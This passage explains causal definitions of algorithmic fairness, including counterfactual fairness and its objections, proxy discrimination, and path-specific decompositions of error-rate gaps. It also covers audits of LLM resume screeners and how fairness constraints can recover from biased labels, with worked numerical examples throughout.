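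Timing is also a problem. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, explains this with a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy wears white make-up to see how New York treats white people. If Murphy's race dates from birth, his education, speech and humour all came later, and living as a black man in the United States shaped all of them. Supposing that he was white at 23 would therefore mean supposing a different life up to that age. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking how many people would have taken the Washington metro if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in 2017. So many earlier events would have to change that there is no single change whose effect we could measure.

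Pearl, the economist James Heckman and others reply that an effect can be well defined even if nobody could bring about the cause. Heckman accuses Holland of confusing defining an effect with estimating it. Counterfactual fairness also avoids part of the timing problem, because it lets everything the attribute affects change too. The rural applicant's income, for example, rose from 38 to 48 when their religion changed. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) describes the criterion as changing a person's race while everything else about them stays the same, which is stricter than the definition.

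The definition holds the background factors U fixed, which also needs justification. In the law school model, it must make sense to say that a student would have had the same "knowledge" if they had grown up as a member of another race.

### The social-constitution objection

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a different objection, which would apply even if we could change anything about a person. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* argues in three steps against modularity, the assumption that we can change one equation in a causal model and leave the others as they were.

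1. To calculate a causal effect, we need a change to the cause that leaves the model's other mechanisms intact.
2. Race and sex, as social categories, partly consist of facts that causal models list as their effects, such as which subjects people are encouraged to study.
3. If we change the category and hold those facts fixed, or the reverse, we change what the category is. The existing equations then no longer tell us what would follow.

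The second step relies on a distinction between causing something and constituting it. Departments and students are part of what makes something a university; they do not cause it to exist in the way that a thrown rock causes a window to break. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give the example of a causal graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass". Modularity would let us replace Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue for all Catholics without changing the meaning of "Catholic" or its other effects. They consider this absurd, because Mass is part of what Catholicism is. They compare it to removing a hydrogen atom from a water molecule, which leaves a hydroxide ion instead of water.

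To find the direct effect of sex in the Berkeley admissions case, an analyst might imagine that everyone applied to the mathematics department, then compare admissions if all reported being male with admissions if all reported being female. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that mathematics is currently a "male-y thing", and that this is part of what sex means in admissions. In a world where men and women applied to mathematics equally, sex might have a different meaning, so we might learn little from the calculation about discrimination in our world.

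They also argue that anyone who worries about sex discrimination already accepts the second step. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is unfair, but discrimination law doesn't exist to prevent it, because earlobes have no social significance. If sex were only a bodily trait, the same would be true of rejecting women.

Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion by considering three views of what race is. If race is a biological essence, we can say what changing it would mean, but scientists and philosophers have extensively criticized that view. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If social relations constitute race, we cannot change it without changing those relations. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may depend on the biological view, which they consider outdated.

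The weakest part of the argument is the move from society to the individual. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can differ from their category, as does Clara, a Catholic who rejects the Pope and has not been to Mass since she was six. Similarly, the meaning of the groups would have stayed the same if one applicant had grown up in another group. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that causal models are supposed to describe general relationships, and that individuals matter only as evidence about those relationships. This reply is convincing for counterfactuals that change a whole society, such as men and women applying to mathematics at equal rates, but less so for the total effect of group membership on one applicant.

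The second step also has to be argued case by case. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann offer no test for distinguishing a constituent of a category from an effect of it. Wages that an applicant lost because an employer was prejudiced look much more like an effect than a constituent.

If the objection is right, it changes what counts as racial bias in a label. In the earlier neighbourhood example, a predictor that reproduced the deduction for living in a segregated area was counterfactually fair because race did not cause residence in the model. If segregation is part of what race is, the deduction is based on race, whichever way the causal arrow points. Kohler-Hausmann makes a similar argument and concludes that we cannot identify discrimination without a moral theory of what people are owed. She leaves that theory for later work, so her account does not give a developer a test to run on a predictor.

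### Treating race as shorthand for many changes

Kusner and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to claim that race and sex cannot be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower interventions, such as changing the name on a job application. Each of these might be possible, although carrying them all out together might not be. On this view, plausible causal chains from the attribute to the outcome are enough, and we don't need a single event that changes a person's race.

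The drawback is that somebody has to list the changes, and different lists can give different answers. Suppose an employer deducts 10 points from an applicant only if both their name and their address suggest group 1. Changing either the name or the address alone restores 10 points. Changing both also restores only 10, so we cannot find the total effect by adding the separate ones. A causal model can represent this interaction, but the developer has to know about it.

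Political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow similarly describe race as a "bundle of sticks" that includes name, neighbourhood and dialect. Kohler-Hausmann objects that this assumes that changing one stick would not alter the effects of the others. She makes the same objection to the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson, who interpret the effect of race on health as the gap that would remain if black people had the same distribution of family and neighbourhood wealth and status as white people. Kohler-Hausmann asks why race would still have its current relationship with health in such a different society.

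### Intervening on a proxy

Kilbertus and colleagues avoid interventions on race or sex by intervening on a proxy P instead. A proxy is a variable that the protected attribute affects, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home, and that we decide should not influence the prediction. A predictor has no proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy,

P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′))

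The definition permits all influences of the attribute except those that pass through the proxy, whereas unresolved discrimination forbids all influences except those that pass through an approved variable.

If the proxy does not affect any other feature, the developer only has to leave it out. If it does, leaving it out is not enough, as Kilbertus and colleagues show with a linear example:

P = αA + N₁

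X = γA + βP + N₂

Ŷ = λ₁P + λ₂X

N₁ and N₂ are background factors, independent of each other and of A. To intervene on the proxy, we replace its equation with P = p and substitute the equation for X into the predictor:

Ŷ = (λ₁ + λ₂β)p + λ₂(γA + N₂)

If λ₁ = −λ₂β, the proxy's direct influence cancels its influence through X, so the prediction does not depend on p. The predictor becomes Ŷ = λ₂(X − βP), and the developer can choose the λ₂ that best fits the labels.

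As a numerical example, let P measure how strongly an applicant's name suggests group 1, and let X be a reference score from former managers. Suppose α = 1, β = −2 and γ = −3. Managers then deduct 2 points for each unit of P, and membership in group 1 lowers the score by another 3 points for reasons unrelated to the name. With λ₂ = 1, the condition gives λ₁ = 2, so the predictor is X + 2P, which adds back what the managers deducted for the name. If the developer left out the name and used X alone, the deduction would remain.

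The corrected predictor equals −3A + N₂, so group 1 still loses 3 points. If those points also reflect prejudice, the predictor has no proxy discrimination but is still biased by its labels or features. Intervening on a name is easier to define than intervening on race, but it removes only discrimination that operates through names.

The developer also has to estimate β, and regressing the reference score on the name alone can give the wrong value. If the groups are equally large and N₁ is −0.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the slope is −3.5 instead of −2, because group membership affects both the name and the score. Adding back 3.5P would overcorrect, so that a name more typical of group 1 raised the prediction. Including A in the regression gives the correct slope here, but only because A is on record and is the only common cause of P and X.

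### Changing what the decision maker perceives

Greiner and Rubin formalized a third reply, which is to suppose a change in what the decision maker believes about a person while the person stays the same. The treatment is the race that an employer or police officer perceives, and the outcome is their decision. Perceptions can change and occur at a definite time, so this approach answers both parts of the manipulability objection.

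In a correspondence study, researchers send employers similar job applications under different names, such as Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington, and compare the responses. In an audit study, they usually send people to apply in person. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that many regard audit studies as the gold standard for detecting discrimination. The approach resembles the reasoning in a US employment ruling, cited by Pearl and described in Phenomenal World (2019), in which the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

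The analysis depends on when race is assumed to be perceived. In a case about traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina, an expert analysed 20,059 forms to see whether being Latino affected what happened after a stop. The judge wanted the analysis to adjust for factors such as drivers' behaviour towards the officer. Kohler-Hausmann points out that such adjustments are questionable under Greiner and Rubin's approach, because the officer's perception of the driver's race may already have influenced what happened after the stop and what the officer recorded.

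The social-constitution objection also applies to perceptions of race. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) argues that perceiving someone's race often involves forming other beliefs about them, such as how wealthy they are. If so, a study that holds perceived wealth fixed removes part of the effect it is meant to measure. Identical credentials can also mean different things to an employer, who may assume, because of segregation, that a black applicant's high school diploma comes from a worse school. Researchers could name the same school on both applications, but then they are deciding which of the employer's assumptions to rule out.

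Kohler-Hausmann thinks audit studies can provide evidence of discrimination because most people agree that applicants with the credentials used in them deserve the same treatment, not because the studies isolate race. She imagines sending a man and a woman with identical CVs to job interviews in identical skirts. If employers offer the man fewer jobs, whether this is sex discrimination depends on what we think workplaces may fairly expect of men and women. She therefore disagrees with Greiner and Rubin mainly about what the results mean. On both accounts, an employer's consistent preference for Emily over Lakisha is evidence of discrimination.

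### What a name swap misses

A name-swap test is easier to run on a predictor than on an employer. The auditor enters the same file twice under different names and compares the predictions. This measures the effect of the name alone at the moment of decision. A predictor that does not use names, or anything derived from them, always passes.

The test does not detect discrimination that is already in the person's record. If a manager refused to promote someone because of their race, their CV lacks the promotion under either name. In the reference-score example, the test even favours the wrong predictor. The predictor that uses X alone passes, although X includes the managers' deductions for names. The corrected predictor, X + 2P, fails because changing the name on the file changes P but not the old reference score.

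The test also does not detect bias in the training labels. In a simplified version of Kusner and colleagues' policing example, a city has two neighbourhoods of 1,000 people each. A fifth of each group commits an offence in both neighbourhoods, but police catch three times as many offenders in the southern neighbourhood as in the other.

| Neighbourhood | Group 0 | Group 1 | Offenders | Offenders arrested |
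|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 200 | 200 | 50 |
| South | 200 | 800 | 200 | 150 |

A model trained on arrests, with neighbourhood as its only feature, predicts a risk of 5% for everyone in the north and 15% for everyone in the south. Changing a resident's name doesn't affect the prediction, so the model passes a test that changes only the name. But the model has reproduced the bias in the arrest records. Its average prediction is 13% for group 1 and 7% for group 0, although 20% of each group offend.

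Counterfactual fairness would rule this model out if a person's race affects where they live because housing is segregated. But to apply the criterion, we have to suppose that a resident had grown up as a member of the other group, and the objections are to this kind of supposition. The criterion would also rule the model out if southern residents really did offend three times as often and police caught every offender, so a violation would not show that the labels were biased.

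When the label is a human judgement, an auditor can swap names at the labelling stage. A lender that trains a model on its underwriters' approvals could give those underwriters identical applications under different names. If they approve one set more often, names are influencing the labels. The test would not reveal discrimination that had already affected the applicants' incomes or credit histories, and there is no equivalent test for arrests already on record.

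## Separating direct, indirect and spurious discrimination

A name swap tests one route by which group membership can affect a prediction, while counterfactual fairness covers all causal routes together. A developer who finds a gap in error rates may want to know how much each route contributes to it. In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) use three simple classifiers to show that the developer cannot work this out from the error rates alone.

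The classifiers predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A is race, W is 1 for people with prior convictions, and Z is 1 for people with a background trait, such as being young, that is correlated with race but not caused by it. In this deliberately extreme example, everyone in group 1 has both prior convictions and the trait, and nobody in group 0 has either. One classifier uses only race (Ŷ = A), another only prior convictions (Ŷ = W), and another only the trait (Ŷ = Z).

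The three classifiers make identical predictions. Each flags every non-reoffender in group 1 and none in group 0, so the gap in false positive rates is 1, the largest possible. The gap has a different source in each classifier. Ŷ = A discriminates directly (A → Ŷ). Ŷ = W discriminates indirectly, through the effect of race on prior convictions (A → W → Ŷ). Race has no effect on Ŷ = Z, whose gap exists only because race and the trait occur together. Zhang and Bareinboim call this non-causal route "spurious", though it can still be harmful. The deduction for living in a segregated neighbourhood, which counterfactual fairness allowed, works the same way.

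### How the routes add up to the gap

We can measure the contributions by starting with the non-reoffenders in group 0 and changing one thing at a time until we reach those in group 1. The table gives the false positive rate at each stage.

| Stage | Ŷ = A | Ŷ = W | Ŷ = Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 as they are | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Change the race that the classifier receives | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Also change prior convictions to what they would have been in group 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
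| Replace these people with the actual members of group 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the formal definitions, let Ŷ[a, W[a′]] be the prediction when the classifier receives race a and the prior convictions that the person would have had in group a′. For a change from group 0 to group 1, among people with Y = 0, the three "counterfactual error rates" are:

- Direct: P(Ŷ[1, W[0]] = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ[0, W[0]] = 1 | A = 0)
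- Indirect: P(Ŷ[0, W[1]] = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ[0, W[0]] = 1 | A = 0)
- Spurious: P(Ŷ[0, W[0]] = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ[0, W[0]] = 1 | A = 0)

Zhang and Bareinboim prove that

gap = direct (0 → 1) − indirect (1 → 0) − spurious (1 → 0)

The indirect and spurious terms have minus signs because they measure the reverse change, from group 1 to group 0. When we change prior convictions in the table, the classifier already receives race 1. The indirect term measures the effect of changing prior convictions back, so we subtract it to get the effect of the original change. The formula holds for any classifier and any structural equations, because the intermediate rates cancel when we add up the steps.

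Suppose the false positive rates at the four stages are 20%, 28%, 40% and 45%. The gap of 25 points consists of 8 direct, 12 indirect and 5 spurious points. If the rates are instead 20%, 35%, 25% and 20%, there is no gap, so equalized odds would not reveal that changing only the race the classifier receives raises the false positive rate by 15 points.

The contributions can depend on the order of the changes. Suppose a classifier flags people only if they are in group 1 and have prior convictions. In the extreme example, changing race first has no effect, and changing prior convictions then raises the rate from 0 to 1, so the whole gap is indirect. If we change prior convictions first, the whole gap is direct. Zhang and Bareinboim prove versions of the formula for both orders, but there is no mathematical reason to prefer either one.

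### What happened when they constrained the gap

Zhang and Bareinboim tested the decomposition on synthetic data with five binary variables. An unconstrained classifier was 90.4% accurate. Its false positive rate was 47.6 percentage points lower in group 1 than in group 0, even though its direct use of the protected attribute raised group 1's rate by 38.1 points.

They then trained a classifier to have half the gap. It was just as accurate, but the direct contribution rose by 23.9 points to 62.0, which accounts almost exactly for the 23.8-point reduction in the gap. The classifier had narrowed the gap by penalizing members of group 1 more heavily for belonging to it.

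Another classifier, with a separate limit on each route, also halved the gap and had an accuracy of 90.1%. It halved the direct contribution to 19.1 points. In the equations that generated these data, each variable depends on whether an odd number of its causes equal 1, so such large opposing effects may be rare in practice.

A separate simulation limited only the total effect of the attribute, as counterfactual fairness does. In the resulting classifier, the direct route contributed −10.2 points to the gap in true positive rates and the indirect route 9.6, so the two nearly cancelled. A near-zero total can therefore hide direct discrimination too.

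They trained their own classifiers on the COMPAS data, using race, prior convictions and demographic information. The unconstrained classifier was 74.6% accurate, with a 7.7-point gap in false positive rates. Constraining the gap reduced it to 0.5 points and lowered accuracy to 73.7%. The paper reports both gaps as negative without explanation. By its definition, this would mean lower false positive rates for black defendants, so it is safer to rely only on the sizes of the gaps.

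Their estimation method did not work for classifiers that used prior convictions, so they removed that feature. The direct contribution was then 6.6 points without a constraint and 1.5 points with a constraint on the overall gap, again in absolute value. Constraining the direct route itself reduced the direct contribution to 0.1 points, with an accuracy of 72.1%.

They could have measured direct discrimination without removing prior convictions. The condition they checked is sufficient for estimating all three contributions, but estimating the direct one requires much less. The data contain the actual prior convictions of white defendants who did not reoffend. An auditor can rerun the classifier on these defendants with only their race changed and count the extra positive predictions. This requires access to the classifier but no causal graph. Estimating the indirect contribution does require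 a causal model, because no record shows what a white defendant's prior convictions would have been had the defendant been black.

### Deciding which routes are acceptable

Measuring the routes does not settle which of them are unfair. Path-specific fairness leaves that choice to whoever applies it. Let Π be the set of routes they consider unfair. In the version that Nilforoshan and colleagues describe, a decision D satisfies the criterion if, for every other group a′,

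E[D(Π, a′) | X] = E[D | X]

where D(Π, a′) is the decision after changing a person's group to a′ along the routes in Π and nowhere else. If Π contains every route from A to D, the criterion becomes counterfactual fairness. Some variants compare people who share only some of the features in X.

Their college admissions example shows how the calculation works. Race A affects educational opportunity E, which affects both preparation for college M and the test score T. Preparation also affects the score. The committee sees only race and the score. Leaving out the random background factors, their equations are:

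- E = 1 in group 0 and E = 0 in group 1
- M = E
- T = 50 + 4E + 4M + E × M

Suppose the committee accepts the effect of race through preparation but objects to the route A → E → T → D, which might reflect access to test coaching. An applicant from group 1 whose background factors are all zero has E = 0, M = 0 and a score of 50. We change race along the objectionable route only by setting E to 1 in the equation for T and leaving M at 0. The committee still sees that the applicant belongs to group 1. The score becomes 50 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 54.

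If we let the change affect preparation as well, M becomes 1 and the score is 50 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 59. If the cut-off is 52 for everyone, the effect through the objectionable route is enough by itself to deny this applicant a place. If the cut-off is 56, only the total effect of race is enough. In practice, applicants who score 50 have different background factors, so the criterion averages the calculation over all these applicants.

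Changing only the route through preparation also gives a score of 54. Each route accounts for 4 points on its own, but together they account for 9 because opportunity and preparation reinforce each other, so someone has to decide how to treat the extra point.

The same terms can describe the Berkeley admissions case, where the moral judgement concerned choice of department. The university's admission rate was 14 percentage points higher for men than for women. Plecko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis* reproduces this gap with a simplified two-department model.

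| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Apply to arts and humanities | 50% | 30% |
| Apply to sciences | 50% | 70% |
| Admission rate in arts and humanities | 10% | 10% |
| Admission rate in sciences | 80% | 80% |
| Overall admission rate | 45% | 59% |

In this model, admissions officers ignore sex, so the direct effect is zero and the whole gap goes through choice of department. If Π contains only the direct route, the university satisfies path-specific fairness. A critic who accepts every number in the table but blames social pressure for women's choices might also include the route through department, and the university then fails by 14 points.

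US law makes a similar distinction. When a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, an employer can defend it by showing that it serves a business necessity. *Causal Fairness Analysis* represents this defence as a list of mediators through which the protected attribute may legitimately affect the outcome.

### The standard fairness model

Drawing a complete causal graph requires a claim about every pair of variables. *Causal Fairness Analysis* simplifies the task with its "standard fairness model", which only requires sorting the variables into four groups:

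- The protected attribute, A.
- Confounders, Z, which A does not affect but which may be correlated with it.
- Mediators, W, which A may affect.
- The outcome, Y, which may be a label, a decision or a prediction.

A and Z may affect W, and all three may affect Y. For COMPAS, Z contains age and sex, while W contains juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge. Analysts don't have to specify whether juvenile offences affect the charge, because both are in W. The model assumes that no unmeasured variable affects more than one of the groups, except for any that link A and Z.

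Under these assumptions, we can compute the effects from observed frequencies, without knowing the structural equations. For a change from group 0 to group 1:

- Total effect = Σ_z [P(y | A = 1, z) − P(y | A = 0, z)] × P(z)
- Direct effect = Σ_z,w [P(y | A = 1, z, w) − P(y | A = 0, z, w)] × P(w | A = 0, z) × P(z)
- Indirect effect = Σ_z,w P(y | A = 0, z, w) × [P(w | A = 1, z) − P(w | A = 0, z)] × P(z)
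- Spurious effect = observed gap − total effect

The direct effect is the average difference in outcomes between the two groups among people with the same confounders and mediators. The indirect effect is the change in group 0's average outcome if it had the mediators of group 1 but was otherwise unchanged. The simplified Berkeley model has no confounders, so the indirect effect of a change from women to men is 0.1 × (0.3 − 0.5) + 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.5), or 14 percentage points.

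The results can change completely with the sorting. Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*. Their software applies these formulas and uses a language model to describe the results. They tried it on US census data about whether people earn more than $50,000 a year.

With education as the confounder and weekly working hours as the mediator, women were 19 percentage points more likely than men to have a low income, and 16 of those points were a direct effect of sex. With relationship and native country as the confounders, and hours and occupation as the mediators, the gap was 17 points, but 97% of it was spurious and the total effect of sex was only half a point.

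Berarducci and colleagues conclude from the second analysis that there was no substantial discrimination. But "relationship" in this dataset is a person's role in the household, with values that include husband and wife. Sex affects which of these values a person can have, so the variable should not be treated as a confounder. Education is also a doubtful choice if sex affects how long people study. The formulas produce an estimate even when a variable is in the wrong group, and the estimate does not reveal the error.

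### When the recorded label is biased

Zhang and Bareinboim call Y the "true outcome". They calculate each error rate only among people with a particular value of Y, so if Y is a biased record of the outcome, they compare the wrong people.

Suppose a classifier flags everyone with prior convictions and does not use race, and suppose race does not affect prior convictions. Each racial group has 100 people, of whom 40 reoffend. In both groups, 32 of the 40 reoffenders and 12 of the 60 others have prior convictions. Police catch every reoffender in group 1 but only a random half of those in group 0.

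| People compared | Number | With prior convictions | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, group 0 | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Did not reoffend, group 1 | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| No rearrest, group 0 | 80 | 28 | 35% |
| No rearrest, group 1 | 60 | 12 | 20% |

The false positive rates are equal when measured against true outcomes, but when measured against recorded labels, the rate is 15 points lower in group 1. The classifier does not use race, so the direct contribution to this gap is zero. Race does not affect prior convictions, so the indirect contribution is also zero, and the whole gap is therefore spurious.

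Yet race and prior convictions are not associated in the population, where 44 people in each group have prior convictions. They are associated only among people with no rearrest, because in group 0 those people include 20 reoffenders whom police did not catch, 16 of whom have prior convictions. A developer who tried to remove the spurious contribution would correct the classifier for a difference that the police created.

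The direct contribution is more robust. It is zero for a classifier that never uses race, however biased the labels are. But if a classifier does use race, label bias can distort its size. The classifier from the earlier example flags people only if they are in group 1 and have prior convictions. Changing the race it receives would make it flag 35% of the people in group 0 who were not rearrested, but only 20% of the people in group 0 who did not reoffend.

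The direct, indirect and spurious contributions add up to the gap in recorded error rates, so setting all three to zero would make the classifier satisfy equalized odds only on the biased records.

An auditor who decomposes the predictions for everyone doesn't have to select people by a biased label. In the example, the classifier flags 44% of each group, so there is no gap to explain. But this analysis no longer distinguishes correct predictions from mistakes.

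### Auditing language models that screen resumes

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, applied this approach to language models that score job applicants. They used the model's 0-to-100 score as the outcome to decompose, so they did not need a record of past hiring decisions.

To estimate the separate routes, the researchers needed applicants whose sex, race, education and experience were related roughly as they are in the US population, so changing the name on a fixed resume would not have been enough. They took the sex, race, age, state and education of workers aged 18 to 44 from a 2023 census survey. They estimated years of experience from a survey that follows people's employment over time, and added first names typical of each sex and age and surnames typical of each race. They then used fixed rules to turn these profiles into 60,884 resumes for five occupations.

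Yu and colleagues divided the mediators into qualifications (education and experience), which an employer may legitimately consider, and proxies (name and state), which it may not. They computed the contributions in both orders and averaged them, because the two sets can affect each other. They tested four models on text resumes and four on images of resumes, with and without a photo. Analysing sex and race separately gave 120 cases.

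| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| Direct effect although the resume did not state the attribute or include a photo | 49 of 80 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |
| Direct and indirect effects that roughly cancelled | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |

Comparing average scores would have missed the six cases of cancellation. Adding a photo noticeably increased the size of the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

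Yu and colleagues suggest that the 49 direct effects arose because the models inferred sex or race from other details, such as names, and used the inference. But an effect that reaches the model through a name should count as a proxy effect. One possible explanation is that the researchers merged variables with many values into broader categories to make estimation more reliable. If a category contains both male and female names, the method cannot attribute the difference between them to the name, and may count it as direct. The evidence for direct and proxy effects combined is therefore more convincing than the evidence for the split between them.

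Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the method on a model with a known bias. The models they tested, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, are also much weaker than current ones, so the numbers may not apply to newer screeners.

Their classification also accepts score differences that result from past discrimination's effect on qualifications. If employers' prejudice has left women with fewer years of experience, a lower score for that reason counts as a legitimate difference. Yu and colleagues describe this classification as one possible choice, and an auditor could instead treat differences due to experience as illegitimate.

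### Adjusting each route separately

*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to adjust individual routes when the protected attribute is continuous, such as age. Comparing every pair of ages would be impractical, so the method uses derivatives, which measure how quickly the prediction changes with age along a given route.

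They require the derivative to be zero along a forbidden route, and they require the prediction to respond to each feature along an allowed route as strongly as the expected outcome does. The second requirement prevents allowed features from standing in for the protected attribute. In one simulation, the outcome was Y = −A + Z + W plus noise, Z and W were correlated with A, and the direct effect of A was forbidden. When Edström and colleagues penalized a neural network only for using A directly, its responses to Z and W fell by about half because it used them to recover the missing information about A.

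They prove that a predictor can meet both requirements for a forbidden direct route A → Y and an allowed route W → Y only if

∂²E[Y | direct causes of Y] / ∂w∂a = 0

The effect of W on the expected outcome must therefore not depend on A. Suppose each prior conviction raises the risk of rearrest by 5 points at every age. A predictor can then add 5 points per conviction and ignore age. If a conviction instead adds 8 points at age 20 and 2 points at age 50, a predictor that ignores age will get the effect of a conviction wrong for at least one of those ages.

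Their algorithm first trains an ordinary neural network on the labels, then continues training with two penalties. One penalizes responding to A along forbidden routes, and the other penalizes changing the original network's responses along allowed routes. In the simulation above, where both requirements could hold, stronger penalties improved compliance with both. When the outcome was A × Z × W plus noise, they improved compliance on the forbidden route but not on the allowed ones. Developers can weight the two penalties according to which requirement matters more.

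The algorithm learns the allowed responses from the recorded label, so those responses can include label bias. If some of the 5 points per conviction reflect heavier policing, a developer who allows the route through prior convictions also keeps the points that come from policing.

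## When a statistical criterion undoes label bias

In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants per group, equalized odds favoured the copying model, which finds only half of the qualified people in group 1. By contrast, *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) describes conditions under which a lender can train on biased labels, impose equal opportunity on those same labels, and get the most accurate rule for the true outcome. The lender does not need correct labels for the group that the underwriters misjudged. Whether this works depends on how the labels went wrong.

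### The model and the theorem

The starting point is the best possible rule for predicting the true outcome Y* from the features, which may differ between the groups. People whom this rule accepts are "above the line", and the others are below it. Blum and Stangl assume the following:

- The same share of each group is above the line.
- The rule is wrong about a share η of people, and this share is the same in both groups and on both sides of the line. No model could avoid these errors, because the features do not reveal them.
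- The labels for group 0 are correct. In group 1, a random fraction f of the people with Y* = 1 have Y = 0, and nobody with Y* = 0 has Y = 1.
- Group 1 makes up a share r of all applicants.
- The file is so large that sampling error does not matter.

The first two assumptions imply that the groups have equal base rates. "Random" means that a qualified person's chance of a wrong label does not depend on their features.

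Training selects whichever permitted rule makes the fewest errors on the recorded labels. The theorem says that if the permitted rules are those that satisfy equal opportunity on the recorded labels, training selects the best rule for Y*, provided that

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2f) − η] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η) − η(1 − 2f)] > 0

The full version of the theorem also allows some of group 1's records to be missing.

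### A worked case

Suppose there are 4,000 applicants, a quarter of them in group 1. Half of each group is above the line, the unavoidable error η is 10%, and underwriters mislabeled half of the people in group 1 who would repay.

| Group and side of the line | People | Would repay | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, above | 1,500 | 1,350 | 1,350 | 150 |
| Group 0, below | 1,500 | 150 | 150 | 1,350 |
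| Group 1, above | 500 | 450 | 225 | 275 |
| Group 1, below | 500 | 50 | 25 | 475 |

Without a constraint, training produces a rule that rejects everybody in group 1, because even above the line more of its members have Y = 0 than Y = 1. This rule makes fewer errors than the best rule on the recorded labels (550 versus 600) but more on the true outcomes (800 versus 400).

Equal opportunity excludes the rule that rejects all of group 1, because that rule's recorded true positive rates are 90% and 0%. It permits the best rule, whose recorded rates are 1,350/1,500 and 225/250, both 90%. The wrong labels did not change group 1's rate because they affected the same fraction of qualified people on each side of the line.

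The two conditions evaluate to 0.575 and 0.825, so the constraint recovers the best rule. They compare this rule with rejecting everybody and with accepting everybody. On the recorded labels, rejecting everybody makes 1,750 errors, which is 1,150 more than the best rule, and accepting everybody makes 2,250, which is 1,650 more. Dividing these differences by the 2,000 people on each side of the line gives the two values.

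We only need to compare the best rule with these two extremes. Any other rule rejects some people above the line, accepts some below it, or does both. If it does both, we can partly undo each change in a way that keeps the true positive rate the same and reduces the number of recorded errors. Once only one kind of change is left, equal opportunity requires it to be equally large in both groups. The number of recorded errors is then linear in the size of the change, so it is lowest either at no change or at the extreme.

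The constraint works because the labels in group 0 are accurate. Rejecting 100 of the 500 people above the line in group 1 would reduce recorded errors by 10, since 55 of the 100 have Y = 0 and 45 have Y = 1. But the lender would also have to reject 300 of the 1,500 people above the line in group 0, which would add 240 errors.

With some algebra, the first condition becomes

r × f < (1 − 2η) / (2 − 2η)

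The second condition always holds if η is below one half. When η is 10%, the right-hand side is 4/9. Unconstrained training finds the best rule if f alone is below 4/9, so the constraint is needed only if underwriters mislabel more than 44% of the qualified people in group 1. The constraint then works for any f below 100% if group 1 is a quarter of the applicants, but fails once f exceeds 59% if group 1 is three quarters of them.

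### Equalized odds and demographic parity

Equalized odds does not work in this case. The best rule has a recorded false positive rate of 10% in group 0 (150/1,500) and 37% in group 1 (275/750), so the criterion excludes it. If the model can accept any proportion of the people on either side of the line, the permitted rule with the fewest recorded errors treats group 1 correctly, but in group 0 it accepts 30% of the people below the line and rejects 3% of those above it. This rule makes 800 errors on the true outcomes, as many as the rule trained without a constraint.

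Blum and Stangl write that demographic parity has similar limitations here as when records are missing. In their missing-records example, half of each group would repay and the features predict repayment perfectly, but half of the records of people who would repay are missing from group 1. The best rule then accepts a third of the people left in group 1's data and half of group 0, which violates demographic parity.

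Their remark is wrong for flipped labels, because flipping a label does not change how often a classifier accepts people. The best rule in the worked case accepts half of each group whatever the labels are, so demographic parity permits it. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2024) derived conditions under which training with demographic parity recovers the best rule. For the worked case, these conditions also evaluate to 0.575 and 0.825. But they also hold in the example of missing records, where demographic parity excludes the best rule, so they seem reliable only for flipped labels.

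| Problem in group 1's records | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positives have the label Y = 0 | Permits the best rule | Excludes it | Permits it |
| Random positives are missing | Permits the best rule | Permits it | Excludes it |

### When the assumptions fail

Suppose that 50% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 are above the line, and η is still 10%. The best rule's true positive rate is 0.45/0.50, or 90%, in group 0. In group 1 it is 0.18/0.26, or 69%, because a larger share of the qualified people are below the line. Equal opportunity therefore excludes the best rule, even if every label is correct.

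If half of the qualified people in group 1 have wrong labels, constrained training still gives group 1 the right rule. But it rejects 23% of the people above the line in group 0, to lower that group's true positive rate to 69%. It makes 677 errors on the true outcomes, compared with 560 for unconstrained training, which rejects everyone in group 1. The constraint still benefits qualified people in group 1, but it no longer improves overall accuracy.

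Blum and Stangl acknowledge that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They defend the assumption for certain crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. A lender cannot check the assumption from its own data, because the data would look the same if group 1 really had fewer people who would repay.

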